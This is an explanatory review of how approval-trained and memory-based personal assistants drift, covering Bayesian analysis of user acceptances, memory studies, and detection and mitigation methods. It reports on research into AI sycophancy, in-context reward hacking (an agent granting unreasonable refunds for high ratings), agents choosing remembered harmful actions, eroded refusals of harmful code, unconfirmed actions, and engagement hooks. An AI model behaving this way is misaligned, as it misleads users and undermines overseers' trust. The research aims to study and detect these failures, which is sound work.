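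Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded something close to it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to prefer answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

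The researchers trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. They gave every copy the same 3,000-plus messages, written to invite unwarranted agreement. They used the grader from their preference audit, rather than the judge used in training, to measure how often each model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. Models trained on the value rubrics did so 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points.

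The gap ran in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap kept growing, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, so 1,000 steps may not have been enough to show its full size. But part of the 2.95 points comes from the opposite rubrics making the model less agreeable. The value rubrics raised inappropriate agreement only about 2 points above the 37.89% rate of a model trained under a neutral judge.

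The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers searched for values likely to produce the effect. When they tried 20 values picked at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. They also used only one small model and one training algorithm. A company building a morning assistant would choose its values deliberately, though, and supportiveness and empathy are natural choices for a product that comments on people's sleep and families. A developer could easily approve a rubric for either without noticing that it penalises disagreement.

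### When the user accepts what the assistant suggests

A user's agreement is weak evidence that a claim about her is true, even though she knows her own life. Bertram Forer showed why in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on the results. The students rated the sketch's accuracy at 4.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. They had all received the same 13 statements, including one that they tended to be critical of themselves. Forer had taken most of the statements from a newsstand astrology book.

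The students may have been right to accept the statements, since most people are critical of themselves at times. Their mistake was to take the sketch as evidence that the test had measured something specific to them. Nearly everyone gives high marks to a description that fits nearly everyone, so the students' ratings couldn't be used to tell a good test from a worthless one.

Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985) and Furnham and Schofield (1987) reviewed the later research and reported that people accept a description more readily when they believe it was prepared for them personally and when it is flattering. Users have good reason to believe that an insight drawn from their own calendar and sleep records was prepared for them, and training on approval pushes the assistant towards flattery. The old experiments used vague statements,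 but an assistant can be precise. It might tell a user that she slept less than six hours on Tuesday because of messages. She can check how long she slept but can't easily check whether messages were the reason, and the precise number may make the doubtful explanation more convincing.

How strongly a user's acceptance supports an insight depends on how often users accept false ones. Suppose that 30% of the assistant's insights are true, and that users accept true ones 90% of the time and false ones 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an insight is true by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After three acceptances they are about 0.91, a probability of about 0.48, so the insight is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

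Now suppose the developer assumes that users would catch most mistakes and accept false insights only 10% of the time. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds by 9, and the same three taps give a very different answer:

| Acceptances | Probability the insight is true, if users accept 70% of false ones | Probability the system calculates, if it assumes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
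| 2 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.997 |

The system's only mistake is one assumption about the user; its arithmetic and its record of what she did are correct. It can't correct that assumption from the log of acceptances alone, because the log doesn't show which accepted insights were false. With the true rates, the system would need 16 acceptances to justify 95% confidence.

Even 0.48 is too high if the three taps aren't independent. A user who accepted the claim on Monday may accept it on Wednesday because she remembers it, or because she doesn't want to contradict herself. If the later taps only repeat the first, the probability stays at 0.36. The claim may also have become true because she changed her behaviour in response to it, as happened with the evening forecast.

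Rejections are more informative than acceptances. With the same rates, users reject 10% of true insights and 30% of false ones, so one rejection divides the odds by 3 and lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.125. It takes more than four acceptances to cancel that out. Chai similarly found that low ratings of its chatbots were more useful than high ones. A reward of +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree" doesn't account for this difference.

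Training an assistant on acceptance makes each acceptance weaker evidence that an insight is true. As the assistant learns which wording people agree with, it can raise the acceptance rate of false insights from 70% towards the 90% that true ones get. If the rates become equal, the probability that an insight is true stays at 0.30 however many acceptances it gets. A system that still assumes a 10% acceptance rate for false insights would wrongly raise its estimate with every acceptance.

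### What carries over from mathematics to people

The collapse results come mostly from mathematics tasks and one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Alibaba's Qwen models. Some Qwen models appear to have had popular mathematics tests in their training data. None of the collapse experiments described here trained an assistant on claims about a real person, so the figures of 400, 600 or 1,000 steps don't predict when such an assistant would fail.

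The early improvement may not carry over either. It depends on the answers the model favours usually being right, which is plausible for school mathematics because its training data contains so much of it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models could learn from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where they had strong prior knowledge, but not on puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points). Llama models, which lacked comparable preparation, failed in all three areas. An assistant has plenty of general information about sleep but starts with almost none about this user's sleep, so even on the first day, agreement among its own answers may be a poor guide to whether they are right.

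The incentive to give one answer to everything also applies to personal assistants, because it comes from the reward and not the subject. A mathematics model might always answer "0", and a personal assistant would say something like "you can be hard on yourself when you're tired". The assistant would write this confidently and produce it consistently from almost any week of data. Its own check would find no contradiction, and Forer's students would have accepted the statement. The statement would score highly on all four self-validated rewards, even though the user would learn almost nothing from it.

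A personal assistant may also get particular claims wrong without collapsing altogether. When He and colleagues trained a model on 128 problems or fewer, it didn't collapse within 600 steps, though it did with 512 or more. They then picked 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The majority answers stayed wrong and the model's attempts increasingly agreed with them, even as its scores on separate mathematics tests improved. Researchers who care about mathematics in general can reasonably call that safe. But if the 32 problems were questions about one user's life, the assistant would have become more certain of its mistakes about her, and its better scores elsewhere would hide them.

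## Can the drift happen through memory alone, without retraining?

Drift can happen through memory alone, at least in experiments. Whatever an assistant has saved about a user becomes part of the input to its next answer, so an assistant whose weights never change can still become more agreeable, repeat whatever earned high ratings before, and treat its own guesses as established facts. There is very little evidence on whether these effects keep growing over months of real use.

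### How a model with fixed weights adapts

An assistant's policy responds to everything in its prompt. In the earlier example, with only Tuesday's records in the prompt, the assistant had a 30% probability of making the claim about late messages and a 5% probability of giving the compliment about coping. If the prompt also contains the saved note "she likes encouragement", those probabilities might become 15% and 40% with the same weights. Deleting the note would restore the old probabilities.

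*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the cycle that makes this possible. An agent chooses what to write down, condenses and merges its notes, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new task, and revises or drops old ones. Feedback on earlier tasks can also change its rules for what to save. In the OpenClaw-RL tests with a separate learner for each simulated user, adapting through memory was about as fast as retraining.

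The morning assistant could save facts about the user, her reactions to earlier messages, and its own conclusions about her. These all return as text in the same prompt, where a guess looks just like a fact unless the notes record each statement's source.

### How a guess turns into a fact

Suppose the assistant keeps notes on the user's sleep and tidies them up from time to time:

| Date | What the assistant has to go on | What it saves |
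|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A short night and forty messages | "Late messages may be cutting into her sleep" |
| 4 March | The note from 3 March | "Late messages cut into her sleep" |
| 10 March | A short night, six messages and the shortened note | "Another bad night caused by late messages" |
| 1 April | The notes from 4 and 10 March | "Late messages are the main cause of her bad nights" |

The tidy-up on 4 March dropped the word "may". On 10 March, six messages look like confirmation of the earlier note, though they would have meant little without it. By April the assistant has two notes that agree, although the second exists partly because of the first. Treating the notes as independent evidence is the same mistake as treating a user's repeated acceptances that way, except that here she doesn't have to tap anything.

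*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that merging notes can quietly turn a hedged finding into an unhedged one. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured a related error in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026). In one example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking with the user, who either accepts or moves on. Weeks later, another pitch arrives. The researchers built 160 scenarios like this into simulated histories of 18 sessions spread over several months.

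Some of the tests ran on two existing personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two models, Qwen and DeepSeek. When the agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. With Qwen, turning memory on made Hermes carry out ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often, and OpenJarvis 11 points. With DeepSeek, the increases were 6 and 4 points.

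Keeping the full conversation instead of notes didn't solve the problem. In separate tests of four models with access to the whole history, an ignored proposal made the models 23 to 44 points more likely to act than if the assistant had never suggested it. A proposal about sales pitches differs from a claim about why someone slept badly, but in both cases the assistant needs to know who said it first and whether the user agreed. Silence is also common in real use. Chen and colleagues found that users didn't take up 24.3% of assistants' proposals in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

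Once a false record is in memory, it tends to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately distorting stored values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 points. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The model was using its memory as intended, so the answers would have looked well supported.

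Deleting a bad note may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes what an agent does, the agent stores a record of what it did, and it later infers the same rule from that record. If the morning assistant had asked only about messages throughout March, it could write the April note again after the note was deleted, because it would still have a month of conversations about messages.

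The researchers compared agents that stored only records of past attempts with agents that also stored the rules they had inferred from them. Over ten rounds of learning on three sets of tasks with three models, the agents that stored only records did better in seven of nine comparisons. The largest difference was on a set of science tasks, where a Llama model succeeded 20.0% of the time with records alone and 7.2% with records and rules. A Gemma model did better with the rules on the same tasks (56.3% against 51.7%), so storing rules isn't always harmful. The evidence that errors in earlier rules lead to errors in later ones is only an association.

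### Mostly right or mostly wrong

If an assistant keeps answering from its own notes and saving its answers, errors needn't build up steadily. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a store of records that a model reads from and adds to but never deletes from. In the main test, 90% of the records were false at the start. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and 8 in between, so the average over all the runs described almost none of them. The average accuracy of users' memories could mislead a developer in the same way, since some users might have good records and others very bad ones.

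The team also used 36 real facts to measure how often a model repeated a falsehood when every record it retrieved was false. The rate was 71% for the facts the model knew least well and 41% for those it knew best. A personal assistant starts out knowing almost nothing about its user's life, so its rate is probably closer to 71%, or even higher.

More capable models had the problem too. In a test of leading models, 85% of runs ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the main experiments used invented worlds and retrieved records at random. Ranking records by similarity instead, as many real systems do, changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. These rates therefore don't predict what would happen in a deployed product.

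### When the assistant remembers what worked

Memory can also drift towards whatever users reward. In-context reward hacking is when a model exploits a score by using feedback in its prompt, without any training. The morning assistant could do this by rewriting its messages. If Monday's insight went unopened, it might give Tuesday's a more alarming headline. It could also change how it works. If users mark it down for saying it couldn't read their calendar, it might start guessing what was in the calendar.

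The design of the memory affects how quickly the assistant drifts. Suppose the assistant saves every message that the user agrees with, and imitates its candid and flattering examples in proportion to their numbers. It starts with ten of each, and the user agrees with 50% of candid insights and 60% of flattering ones, as before. On average, flattery's share of its messages rises from 50% to only about 61% over 428 mornings, because the assistant keeps all its old examples and each new one changes the proportions less. If every update instead replaces the saved messages with those approved since the last update, flattery's share reaches 86% after ten updates, the same share as in the earlier retraining example.

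Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when agents learn from remembered successes. An agent "misevolves" when it improves itself in a way that leads to unintended harm. In one test, the researchers wrote short histories of past actions and feedback for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave seven leading models a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had worked best before, even though it harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the models did this. In one medical case, the remembered successes led the model to reassure a user who had been shot and suggest deep breathing.

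The researchers wrote those histories themselves, so the test shows how models use a misleading record but doesn't measure how often one would arise. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent built up its own memory. It behaved safely until a sudden collapse at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is a clear example of the mechanism, but it comes from one model in one scenario, with only ten test questions at each check.

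Their third experiment used no user ratings. A coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. The comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of these particular strategies from the effect of putting a lot of ordinary coding advice in the prompt.

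*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes later tests in which agents save highly rated interactions and retrieve them for similar requests. It warns that behaviour that worked under certain conditions can become a general strategy. A morning assistant that retrieved its best-rated messages whenever the user had slept badly would run the same risk.

### How one conversation becomes a standing rule

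Memory can cause bad behaviour even when the user hasn't rewarded it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five of Anthropic's Claude models scripted messages in which a user shared painful news and asked for kindness. The models wrote notes about these conversations, and the researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions where the user wanted an honest opinion. In one task, the models chose between two poems, the weaker one supposedly written by the user. The notes made every model pick the user's poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 55% of the time, up from 21%.

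Notes could also make the models too critical if the user had earlier complained about feedback that let errors through. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without notes. With memory, an assistant can apply a request that was reasonable on one occasion to situations where it doesn't belong, and this doesn't always lead to flattery.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may write a note that is broader than what the user said, turning "no need to check with me" during a file clean-up into a rule never to ask for confirmation. Or it may write an accurate note but apply it too widely. When the researchers gave models the original transcripts from similar clean-up tasks, the models still took unsafe actions without checking, though usually less often than with their own notes. Better note-taking would therefore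 fix only part of the problem.

### Real histories and agreement

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o rollback that memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) later tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States took their everyday questions to a study chatbot, asking 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum where the community judges who was in the wrong. In all ten, the community had blamed the person asking. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person had done anything wrong.

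The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that summarised it:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
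| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but gender and politics made no significant difference. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain some of their larger effect. Unrelated conversations raised agreement too, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so part of the effect of a long history may have nothing to do with the user. The researchers also had to discard 38% of the students' histories for Llama because the model produced nonsense when given them.

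Jain and colleagues separately tested whether models adopt a user's political outlook. Students rated how closely policy explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views. Having the history made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. A model that inferred them very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than one that inferred nothing. General agreeableness, by contrast, didn't depend significantly on how well the model understood the student's personality.

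### The experiment with 14 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose Meta study audited people's preferences, also tested personalisation on a larger scale. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw unwarranted agreement with a particular fictional person. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

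A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect didn't come simply from adding a profile. A long series of unrelated questions about maths, science and coding lowered agreement by 1.45 points. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations could raise agreement, but the two studies used different filler, different tests and mostly different models. Long conversations with a fictional person raised agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the message was written for someone else. Personal or social conversation may therefore encourage agreement even when it contains no information about the current user.

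The two studies tested different things, so the smaller average does not correct the earlier study's 45 points. Jain and colleagues used ten conflicts in which the user was always at fault, and they counted any answer that didn't suggest this. The Meta messages covered factual claims and people's opinions of themselves as well as moral questions, and some models almost never agreed inappropriately even without a profile. Both studies found large differences between models, which matter more than either average to a developer choosing one.

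Memory also lets ordinary sycophancy last beyond a single request. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a model normally reacts to something the user has just said, so the pressure to agree often ends with the request. With memory, a belief a user mentioned in March can influence an answer in June without being repeated. *PersistBench* (2026) tested this by removing stored memories from 200 cases designed to reveal sycophancy. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five models, but they still failed about 30% of the time on average. Some of those failures may be mistakes by the judge, which could still see the memories.

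### Does the effect compound?

These experiments show that personal context can increase agreement, but not that agreement keeps increasing as an assistant stores more about a user. If a profile adds 7 points in the first week and still adds 7 points after six months, the bias is constant. The effect compounds only if the extra agreement produces new memories that cause still more agreement.

Even if memory alone causes drift, the drift may level off. Suppose the profile by itself always adds 7 points of bias, and 30% of each month's total bias carries over into the next month through the notes it produces. The bias is 7 points in the first month, 9.1 in the second and 9.7 in the third, and it settles at 10. If all of the bias carries over, it grows by 7 points every month until it reaches a ceiling. A single test of an assistant with a profile could find the same 7 points in either case.

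The Meta experiment can't measure this carry-over, because the researchers wrote the context in advance and each model gave only one response. It does suggest that adding personal material doesn't always increase agreement. When a long conversation with the same fictional person came between the profile and the message, the total increase was 3.53 points, about half the effect of the profile alone. Jain and colleagues hypothesize that mirroring becomes stronger with longer use, but they tested the models only after the two weeks had ended.

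The customer-service simulation did follow an agent over many rounds, but the agent's safety collapsed after one rewarded refund rather than gradually. Real users would also react in ways the simulation didn't include. Some would correct a false memory, and others would get bored with an assistant that always took their side.

The closest study of real people over time is probably *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). It assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers measured changes in the participants, such as how well understood they felt by other people and whether they came to prefer AI for advice. The researchers set each chatbot's level of sycophancy at the start, so the study can't show whether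 an assistant becomes more sycophantic as its memory of someone grows.

To test this directly, researchers could ask an assistant the same questions every month as it builds up memories of a real user, and compare its answers with those of a copy whose memory stopped updating after the first month. If the assistant's answers kept moving further from the copy's while the copy's stayed the same, the growing memory would be the likely cause. There seems to be no published study of this kind yet.

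## How can the drift be detected when the usual metrics look good?

The most direct method is to withhold some of the assistant's insights at random and compare users' behavior with and without them. A developer can also track whether the proxy still correlates with an independent measure of benefit, and anyone who can query the model can test it in simulated conversations. These methods add information missing from the feedback loop's own records, because improvement and drift can both produce more visits, more agreement and more accurate predictions.

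*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a self-revising assistant that answers questions about sports data. Between two 30-day periods three months apart, questions per user grew by a factor of 1.36, and the share of users active on at least three days grew by a factor of 2.27. Better answers could have caused these increases, but so could answers that left users needing to ask again, or a busier sports calendar.

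Heavy use can also accompany harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but a developer who rewarded longer conversations would probably get more such messages.

Counting the users who give up isn't a reliable way to detect the drift either. In tests with simulated users, *UXBench Pro* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.11) across assistants between the share of problems solved and the share of conversations abandoned.

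### What a log of choices can't reveal

In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues ask when an observer can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, sees how it turns out and updates her beliefs. She picks each option with a probability equal to her current belief that it is the best.

Suppose the assistant offers a sleep tip that works 20% of the time and an exercise tip that works 60%. The user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. To her, the sleep tip seems to work 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) and the exercise tip 80%. An unbiased user for whom the tips really work 60% and 80% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, no matter how long the log is. In simulations, classifiers given only the choices were right 50% of the time, no better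 than chance.

The proof also covers what the users believe they experienced, so an honest rating after every tip wouldn't help. Both users would report the same successes equally often. To tell the users apart, the observer needs to know how often the tips really worked.

That result applies to a constant bias, but confirmation bias grows with belief. The surer the user is that something works, the more failures she counts as successes. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias, but they prove that an intervention can. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two kinds of user within 16 rounds if the observer also dictated the choices, and within 27 if it waited for the user to pick the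 option herself.

The same intervention can fail to detect a constant bias. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures look the same to her as to an unbiased user. Although the result is a good argument for intervening, it doesn't justify using this intervention on customers. Nobody has tried the method on people, and Biechy and colleagues think that 16 forced failures would drive users away and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

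### Would users notice?

A developer might hope that users would complain if an assistant became too agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested this with 24 students, who used two chatbots to fix faulty machine-learning programs. One was told to go along with the student's misconceptions, while the other usually corrected them.

On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from zero. Yet they asked both chatbots misconceived questions at similar rates and relied on their advice about equally often, so a usage log would have shown little difference. Their ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly either.

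When the interviewers asked students to compare the chatbots, seven described something like sycophancy, five mentioned other differences such as tone or formatting, and twelve had noticed no difference. Some students attributed the difference to their own questions. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions.

The students did rate the sycophantic chatbot lower for helping them consider alternative ideas, and they believed their programs had improved less with it. Specific questions about results may therefore reveal more than general ratings. But the study was small, each task lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and a non-significant difference in ratings doesn't prove that students liked the chatbots equally. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its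 release, so practice may help people notice such problems.

### Withholding insights at random

An experiment can measure the assistant's influence without deceiving anyone. Take the assistant whose forecasts raised its user's working evenings from 20% to 50% by rearranging her day. Each evening, the experiment would go as follows:

1. The assistant makes its forecast and prepares its changes as usual.
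2. A random draw decides whether it carries them out or leaves the evening alone.
3. The developer records whether she works, from a source such as the times of her sent emails.

The assistant has to prepare the changes every time. Otherwise, the developer would be comparing evenings when the assistant predicted she would work and evenings when it didn't.

If she works on 50% of the exposed evenings and 20% of the withheld ones, the assistant has produced 30 of the 50 percentage points. About 36 evenings of each kind, or ten weeks in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect of 5 points, from 20% to 25%, would take about 1,100 evenings of each kind, or six years for one user, so the developer would have to combine data from many users.

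Withheld evenings also reveal an error in the forecast, which predicts 50% throughout. That is exactly right on exposed evenings but 30 points too high on withheld ones. The developer has to compare predicted and actual rates to see this, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) points out a related weakness in ordinary held-out data for recommender systems, which over-represents popular items and active users. Randomised test data would fix this, but it is expensive to collect.

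The comparison measures different things depending on what replaces the insight. If users are sent nothing, they miss both the claim and the experience of getting a message. To isolate the effect of the assistant's choice, the developer could send a randomly chosen insight instead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a similar baseline, namely how people's preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random.

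Withholding one insight is also different from switching off the assistant. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used natural experiments to estimate, one product at a time, how many clicks Amazon's recommendations caused. It treats the result as an upper bound for the whole system, because shoppers who saw no recommendations at all would search harder for themselves. A user who stopped getting insights altogether might likewise start checking her own sleep records.

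The experiment measures influence, which the user may welcome, as the novelist would. To detect drift, the developer also needs to measure something closer to the user's benefit. For example, the developer could ask her how her week went, using the same words with and without the insights.

### When the effect carries over

The calculation so far assumes that the user returns to her old habits as soon as the assistant stops. Suppose instead that the developer withholds the forecast in randomly chosen weeks, and that each week her rate moves only halfway from its previous level towards 50% (with the forecast) or 20% (without it). The results would then depend on the design:

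| Design and habit | Working evenings with the forecast | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit changes at once | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Random weeks, habit moves halfway each week | 42.5% | 27.5% | 15 points |
| Random four-week blocks, last week only | 49% | 21% | 28 points |
| Habit never fades once formed | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Carry-over hides half of the effect in the second row. Longer blocks recover nearly all of it, but they take more time and discard three-quarters of the data. In the last row, the experiment detects no effect even though the assistant caused the whole change. This could easily happen with beliefs. If the assistant has convinced a user that her sister ruins her sleep, she won't forget it during a week without messages.

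Bo and colleagues handled a milder version of this problem by varying which chatbot students used first. That evens out the effects of practice and tiredness across the two chatbots, but it can't restore someone's earlier beliefs.

To measure lasting effects, the developer should randomise by user, so that some new users never get the insights during the experiment. The participants have to be new because the assistant may already have changed existing users. Users differ from one another more than a single user varies from week to week, so the experiment needs many participants. If users' working rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average difference of 5 points takes about 250 users in each group.

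Large companies already run much bigger experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one at Netflix that changed how prominently the service displayed certain kinds of programme. It ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million users each.

An average over all users can still hide harm to a few of them, as standard benchmarks did when a model targeted the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice. If the assistant raised working evenings by 30 points for 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, and detecting that rise would take about 17,000 users in each group. The developer should compare the groups' extremes as well as their averages.

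Only the developer can randomise across users, but a user who can turn the feature off could run the experiment on herself. She could flip a coin each week to decide whether the feature is on, although she would know the result.

### Tracking the proxy against an independent measure

A developer can also monitor whether the proxy still carries information about benefit. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk propose the Goodhart Divergence Metric (GDM), the correlation between the two over the most recent outputs. If p is an output's proxy score and b is an independent measure of its benefit, then

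GDM = Σ(p − p̄)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

where the sums run over the last W outputs, and p̄ and b̄ are the averages over the same outputs. The value is 1 if score and benefit rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Sahoo and Shenk used a window of W = 128.

One study tested the GDM on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The average proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while accuracy on test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model usually reached its length limit without giving a properly formatted answer. The GDM stayed near zero, ending at −0.020, which correctly indicated that the proxy was useless. This was an easy case because the reward had ignored correctness from the start, so the study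 doesn't show that the metric can detect when a good proxy becomes a bad one.

A low correlation isn't always a bad sign. In the earlier example where worth and error had equal spread, the correlation was only 0.71, yet picking the highest-scoring insight still helped the user. The correlation can also fall because training has removed the worst messages. Those that remain differ little in worth, so most of the variation in their scores is noise.

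A high correlation can be misleading too. If flattery adds two points to the approval of every message, approval rises without any gain in benefit, but the correlation doesn't change. The developer also needs to compare the averages. Sahoo and Shenk's second measure, the Regret Gap, subtracts a scaled gain in the true reward from the gain in the proxy. They set the scale during the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together then. But in their experiment, accuracy on a small held-out set had already fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476, so the assumption failed.

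A third diagnostic used the same features as the reward, and length dominated it. Its score rose nearly to the maximum and no longer gave any information about correctness. A satisfaction survey could fail in the same way for an assistant trained on approval.

The main obstacle is measuring benefit independently, because there is no correct answer to check a morning insight against. If the developer asked each user for a careful assessment once a week, collecting 128 from one person would take two and a half years. Even then, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to 0.17 in either direction. Combining data from many users is faster, but it hides which users the proxy fails for.

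### Testing longer conversations

Developers can check for some kinds of drift before release by simulating users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes one such test. A language model plays a user with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief validated. The simulated user talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns, and another model scores every chatbot reply for risk.

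Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. A test that scores only the first reply would miss this increase. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's later replies were also less concerning for at least five turns.

The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the test shows what can go wrong but not how often. Clinicians' ratings correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.49), though two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41). Outsiders can run the test because it needs only ordinary access to a model, but that also means it leaves out users' saved memories and other features of the finished product. The test conversations, at ten turns, are also far shorter than months of morning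 messages.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for attempts to retain users. One of its nine target behaviours is the "engagement hook", any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. The others include flattery and failing to disclose being an AI. Across all nine, violation rates for 26 models ranged from 13.8% of checks for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3. The researchers chose messages that had drawn violations from older models, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

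They also tested 16 models on real conversations of two to five turns. The user's messages were fixed in advance and couldn't change in response to the model under test, so the test can't show whether a hook works. It also omits notifications and long-term behaviour, where a morning assistant would have most of its opportunities to use hooks.

The developer can check real logs for hooks in the assistant's replies when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found explicit farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A user who says goodbye usually has what she came for, so a reply that raises a new question or hints at an insight to come tomorrow is easier to recognise as an attempt to keep her. If such replies become more common from one version to the next, the developer has a warning that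 return visits alone would not provide.

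## What reduces the drift, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce the drift by optimising the proxy less hard, collecting a better proxy, removing the assistant's incentive to change its user, or altering the finished assistant's instructions and memory. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations and small models. Many also need independent information about the true goal, which a personal-data loop rarely provides.

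### Stopping early

Over-optimisation does its damage after performance on the true goal has peaked, so a developer could stop training before then. But the peak is hard to find when the developer can't observe the true goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a linear function of those frequencies, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. The proxy and the true goal each have such a direction, and the angle between them, θ, measures how wrong the proxy is. At 0°, the proxy and the true goal rank all policies the same way. Training follows the proxy's direction until it hits a limit, such as a probability that can't go below zero, and then turns to move along that limit. Each turn slows the proxy's growth and may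 take the policy in a direction that lowers the true reward.

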